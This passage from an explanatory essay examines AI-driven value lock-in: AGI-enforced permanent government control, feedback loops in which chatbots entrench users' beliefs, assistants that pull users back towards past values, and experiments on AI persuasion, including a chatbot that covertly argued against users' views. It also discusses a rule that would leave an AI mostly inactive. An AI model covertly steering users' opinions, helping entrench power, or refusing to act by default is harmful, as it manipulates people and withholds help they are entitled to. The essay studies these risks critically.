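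MacAskill replies that values could settle after a history of upheaval, as a roulette ball settles in one slot after bouncing unpredictably. Values changed in the past because rulers died, couldn't choose what the next generation would believe, and couldn't build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes. Inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals also upset their plans. He thinks advanced AI could remove most of these causes. If the chance of abandoning a value fell to 0.1 percent per century, the value would have a 95 percent chance of lasting 5,000 years.

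MacAskill's main example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. In it, a dominant government wants its constitution to last forever. The government could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build every police and military robot to obey that AGI. It could store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it could reload the original AGI to check that they still had the same goals. He compares this with calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

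This plan works only if developers can give an AGI exactly the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. Partial success might be worse than failure, because if the original system misunderstood the constitution slightly, every later check would compare new systems against that misunderstanding and so preserve it.

A second mechanism is control over the values of new minds. Most future minds may be AI systems, whose values their makers can choose, and parents might one day choose their children's preferences too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morals improve in a similar way, a generation that designs its successors to agree with it could end that improvement, even without a dictator. People might also edit their own minds, for example to make their faith immune to evidence.

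Much longer lives would have a similar effect. British abolitionists got their chance in Parliament after the prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806. If leaders never died, or could leave behind AI copies of themselves, campaigners would get far fewer such chances.

A government could secure permanent control in stages. If it were sure of ten years in power, it could use them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It depends on each period being safer than the last. If every period carried a 10 percent risk of losing power, the government would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If the risk started at 10 percent and halved each period, its chance of surviving forever would be about 81 percent.

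MacAskill argues convincingly that past change is weak evidence about a world with these technologies, but his case is weaker on how likely lock-in is. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be. That figure is a personal judgment, and competing governments or companies might keep disrupting one another's plans.

### Learning from people the system has influenced

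Even without a dictator or AGI, values could also become harder to change. AI systems learn from what people write and approve of, and people increasingly form their opinions with the help of AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop can entrench whatever people already believed.

In their mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy observations and tells an AI system their current estimate. The system combines the estimates and reports the result, and people then adjust their own. But each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the system earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report a more confident estimate back to the system, and the cycle repeats.

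Whether this matters depends on the number of people multiplied by how much the system trusts them and how much they trust the system. Suppose there are 100 people, the system gives each person's estimate a tenth of the weight that the person claims for it, and people discount the system's report by the same factor. Evidence then returns to each person with 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 times its original weight. Qiu and colleagues prove that when this product is above 1, the group never settles on the truth. With both trust levels at 0.12, for example, each round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by 1.44, and ten round trips multiply it by about 38. Old evidence then outweighs new observations, so errors in the earliest evidence decide the result. In simulations with a product of 0.9, the group's estimate approached the truth in every run, but at 1.1 every run converged on a false value.

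The threshold looks easy to cross with millions of users, but people usually give each individual less weight as a group grows, which lowers the product. The model is also about facts, and some moral questions may have no true answer, although early accidents could still decide which views a society settles on.

Qiu and colleagues then gave 100 copies of a language model different opinions on four topics, including population decline and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that knew the whole group's opinions. On every topic, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the result shows how language models behave when they trust an authority, and people may be more stubborn.

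Their evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. The researchers picked out concepts related to morality, politics and religion and measured how varied they were. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

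Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right. Something else could have changed when the new versions arrived. People might also raise fewer moral topics with a chatbot because they have started using it for spreadsheets, even though their values are as varied as before.

### An assistant that remembers who you were

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a different loop, in which each person has their own assistant. The assistant updates its estimate of the user's values gradually, so the estimate is always somewhat out of date. By acting on it, the assistant pulls the user back towards values they used to hold. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and so do the values that would suit those circumstances.

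In the simplest version, one person and one assistant face circumstances that change at a steady speed. The person's values lag behind circumstances by (*a* + *u*) / (*u* × *l*) steps, where *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *u* is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the person's values, and *l* is how fast the person learns from circumstances. With the paper's default settings (*a* = 0.1, *u* = 0.1, *l* = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps. It would be 20 without the assistant's pull, and 24 with the pull if the assistant updated five times as fast.

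People might not notice. In the model, they stop using an assistant when its picture of them no longer matches, but they keep trusting it if they and the picture are out of date in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

The lag gets worse if public opinion also shapes institutions. Suppose institutions respond to opinion as quickly as people respond to circumstances. Even without AI, society then changes at half the speed it would if institutions ignored opinion. An assistant whose pull equals its updating speed lowers that fraction from a half to a third.

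The model uses no data from real people, and it assumes that values are better when they suit current conditions. By that standard, a Quaker who refused to own slaves in Barbados was badly adapted, because the island's economy rewarded slavery. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that fitting in is morally right, and they accept that resisting social change can be a duty. The slowdown doesn't depend on that assumption about values, though, because an assistant that pulled people towards their past views would delay good and bad changes alike.

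### How far AI moves opinion now

All these loops require AI systems to influence people, and two experiments from 2026 give very different impressions of how strongly they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes.

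The debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. When the researchers let people donate some of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI systems' advantage over debaters seems to come from the number of factual claims they can make, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

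Most of the effect faded. Among people resurveyed 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

These participants knew they were discussing a political issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion. They built a chatbot for everyday tasks, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

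| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point, not distinguishable from zero | 21 points |

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw the subject mentioned. But lack of exposure isn't the whole explanation, since people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the subject saw more of the arguments and were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it.

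The gap between the two methods may shrink with time, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. If it faded as fast as the effects in Hackenburg's study, it would fall to about 0.05 standard deviations in ten months. Covert persuasion might also add up over the years, but if each eight weeks added 0.034 standard deviations and earlier gains faded at the same rate, the total would level off at about 0.11. This rough calculation combines two different studies, but it suggests that a company would struggle to change a society's opinions just by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations.

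Neither experiment tested whether AI can keep people's views from changing. An assistant that agrees with its users can slow changes in their views without persuading them of anything new, and its agreement gives them little reason to suspect bias. The participants were also adults giving opinions on policies. Children who grow up asking an AI system about right and wrong might be affected much more, or for longer, and nobody has had time to find out.

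### Six answers to one parent

Designers have several ways to keep an AI system from fixing accidental values in place, and these would lead to different behaviour on disputed norms, such as whether parents may smack their children. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a paper arguing against training AI on aggregated preferences, cites UNICEF estimates that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, a category broader than smacking. Only about 30 percent of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, though in some countries a majority do. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions.

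Suppose a parent asks an AI assistant whether to smack a six-year-old who keeps hitting a younger sibling.

| Design option | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Act only on values that recur across societies | Help the parent protect and teach both children, but take no side on smacking |
| Collect judgments independently | Give the answer that most people gave in private, before they saw anyone else's |
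| Keep several value systems in play | Explain how different traditions would answer and let the parent choose |
| Update the target as norms change | Follow current opinion, and change its advice when opinion changes |
| Set a floor of fixed commitments | State the law and the evidence of harm accurately, even if the parent hopes to hear something else |
| Delay irreversible choices | Give advice for now, while its developers avoid building any permanent rule about smacking into it |

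### Relying on what people share

A system that acted only on recurring values could give some well-founded advice, since people in most societies value helping their kin. But bad values recur too. Before the 1780s, tolerance of slavery was far more widespread than opposition to it, and violent discipline is very common today. Designers could have the system use recurring values only as reasons to help or to refuse, and never treat a practice as acceptable just because it is common. They could also give more weight to agreement between societies that have had little contact.

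That reply would have kept a system in 1750 from endorsing slavery, but the system would not have opposed it either, and slavery would have continued. This option therefore protects people from one society's peculiar values but leaves the system silent about wrongs that nearly every society commits.

People also copy one another and, increasingly, AI systems, which makes a large sample of judgments much less informative than it looks. Collecting judgments independently addresses this problem. If consulting the same assistant gave people's judgments a correlation of just 0.1, 1,000 judgments would give an estimate of average opinion only about as precise as one from ten independent judgments. Qiu and colleagues note that developers usually treat human feedback as if AI had not influenced it. Asking people before they consult an assistant would reduce the resulting double counting in their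 model.

But parents who answer in private are still influenced by whether they were smacked as children, and no survey can remove the influence of upbringing. The best argument for asking privately is only that it removes the influences designers can control, including that of their own product. Private answers also miss what people learn from hearing one another's arguments, so designers could ask before and after discussion and keep both sets of answers.

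The method also doesn't specify whose private answers count. Most adults worldwide would tell the parent that physical punishment isn't necessary, but in some countries most would say it is.

### Keeping alternatives alive

A designer could avoid that choice by keeping several value systems in play. This works directly against global value lock-in, in which, by definition, powerful actors come to hold a narrower range of values. Tomašev and colleagues model what can happen without it. Two groups live in different conditions, one best suited by a value of +1 and the other by −1. If people respond much more strongly to one another than to their own conditions, both groups end up at 0, which suits neither. A single list of values that a developer applies to everyone has a similar effect, even if the groups have little contact.

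Kazeev and Phan object that some of the values a pluralist system would preserve are terrible. They mention acceptance of wife-beating, caste segregation and the death penalty for leaving a religion, each of which has hundreds of millions of supporters. They argue that an assistant can't stay neutral on such views and must either go along with them where they are popular or overrule them.

Pluralists can answer that they already accept limits. An assistant can explain why some people approve of wife-beating without helping anyone do it. This is a good answer, but the proposal leaves out the hardest part until someone decides what the limits are. Pluralism is most convincing as insurance against the possibility that prevailing moral views are wrong. People in 1750 who wanted to preserve the full range of moral opinion would have kept the Quakers' objections to slavery in circulation, even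 if they thought the Quakers were wrong.

AI could also preserve the variety of views in a society while making it harder for individuals to change theirs. For example, a personal assistant that always gave strict parents advice that matched their strictness would have both effects.

### Following change without causing it

The lag in Tomašev's model suggests that assistants should update their picture of people's values quickly. Tomašev also proposes weakening an assistant's influence on a person's values whenever those values fall behind what the situation requires. The assistant would then have to know which values the situation requires, and designers who knew that would already have solved most of the problem. Very fast updating is also risky, because the assistant and its users could push each other back and forth without settling.

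A deeper objection is that the system helps cause the changes it follows. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a system that learns from its users also shapes what it will learn next. If an assistant gradually made parents more comfortable with smacking, and then updated to match them, anyone checking its records would see only that it had followed public opinion.

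Kanwal and Tran think designers can't avoid influencing people, so they propose limiting that influence. A system would pursue people's wellbeing without manipulating them or setting their short-term wants against their deeper commitments. People should also still approve of what happened when they look back. This last test is weak because the person looking back has preferences that the system helped to form. Comparing users with people who hadn't used the system, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, would be more informative, but such people may become hard to find.

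An AI system that keeps updating its values to match a society's could adopt worse values when the society does, even if it has no influence on that society. Updating prevents old accidents of history from becoming permanent, but it also means the system picks up new ones immediately.

### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan would drop aggregated preferences as the main target. Their AI would aim to solve the user's problem competently, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Cultures could still differ on everything within these constraints, from manners to the balance between family duty and independence.

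They have good reason to treat honesty as a constraint rather than one goal among several. A system that optimized only for results might learn to lie for people's benefit, for example by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. This constraint would also limit the kind of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues observed, in which false claims worked about as well as true ones.

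Critics say the floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan reply that the origin of these commitments matters less than whether people can test them against something other than popularity. People can check accuracy against facts and competence against outcomes. For lawfulness, Kazeev and Phan look at whether a society applies its rules predictably and to everyone. They admit that preferring such tests is also part of a tradition.

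Their reply is strongest for accuracy and weakest for lawfulness. Colonial slave codes could be quite predictable, and helping someone escape from slavery broke the law. Kazeev and Phan say that respecting the rule of law doesn't mean that every statute is just or that an AI must carry out every lawful request. A system with their floor could therefore have refused to help a slaveholder, but it is much less clear that it could have helped someone escape.

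The floor also settles less about smacking than Kazeev and Phan suggest. It requires the assistant to tell the parent about the developmental and mental health harms that the World Health Organization recognises. But smacking is legal in much of the world, and no benchmark can determine how to weigh obedience or parental authority against those harms. They themselves say that choosing a goal is a legitimate matter of values when people disagree about it. Better information might change many parents' minds, but a parent who knew all the facts could still disagree.

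### Waiting, and what it costs

Designers could also postpone choices that nobody can undo, as CEV would when predictions of what people would want on reflection vary widely. An assistant can answer the smacking question now, because its answer can be improved next year. Designers would have reason to postpone a rule for how all future minds treat their young, because it might be impossible to undo.

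An AI that waits for agreement can easily end up doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran discuss a rule, proposed by Micah Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI may act only if the result would be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences a person might come to have. Inaction always passes this test and almost nothing else does, so an AI following the rule would often do nothing. Meanwhile, children go on being hit, just as people would have remained enslaved while a cautious system in 1750 waited for agreement.

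Some opportunities for agreement also disappear once the outcome is known. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares such agreements to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes the house. Two countries that each have an even chance of dominating the future might agree now that the winner will leave the loser a fair share, but once one has won, it has no reason to sign.

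Both objections are reasonable, but they mostly apply to delaying every decision. A designer can make reversible decisions immediately and delay only the few that would bind people for centuries. Countries could still make early deals, preferably ones that protect several value systems and that later generations can renegotiate.

But somebody would have to enforce the delay. A world authority strong enough to stop everyone else from making irreversible choices would hold the kind of temporary power that, on MacAskill's account, its holders could extend step by step. It would need a fixed end date and rivals able to enforce that date. Delay also wouldn't help with accidents of history that everyone alive shares. In those cases, predictions of what people would want on reflection would vary little, so the rule would let the system go ahead.

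### The choice has a history too

Designers can combine these options, for instance by requiring honesty, preserving many value systems that meet that requirement, and delaying anything irreversible. But they still have to decide how much weight to give each option, using values that come from the same history they are trying to guard against. For example, someone from a country that ended its religious wars through toleration may find pluralism natural, while someone who grew up under a corrupt government may care more about predictable law.

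Testing the options on familiar cases doesn't avoid this problem. A designer who rejects an option because it tolerates smacking children has already decided that smacking is wrong. A designer in London in 1750 might have rejected any method that condemned slavery, because such an odd result seemed to show that the method was flawed.

Kazeev and Phan suggest that developers publish their floor in numbered versions, give reasons for each part, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Developers could do the same with any of the other options. Some societies value openness to challenge more than others do, but people who don't value it could still see what the designers had chosen and argue for something else.
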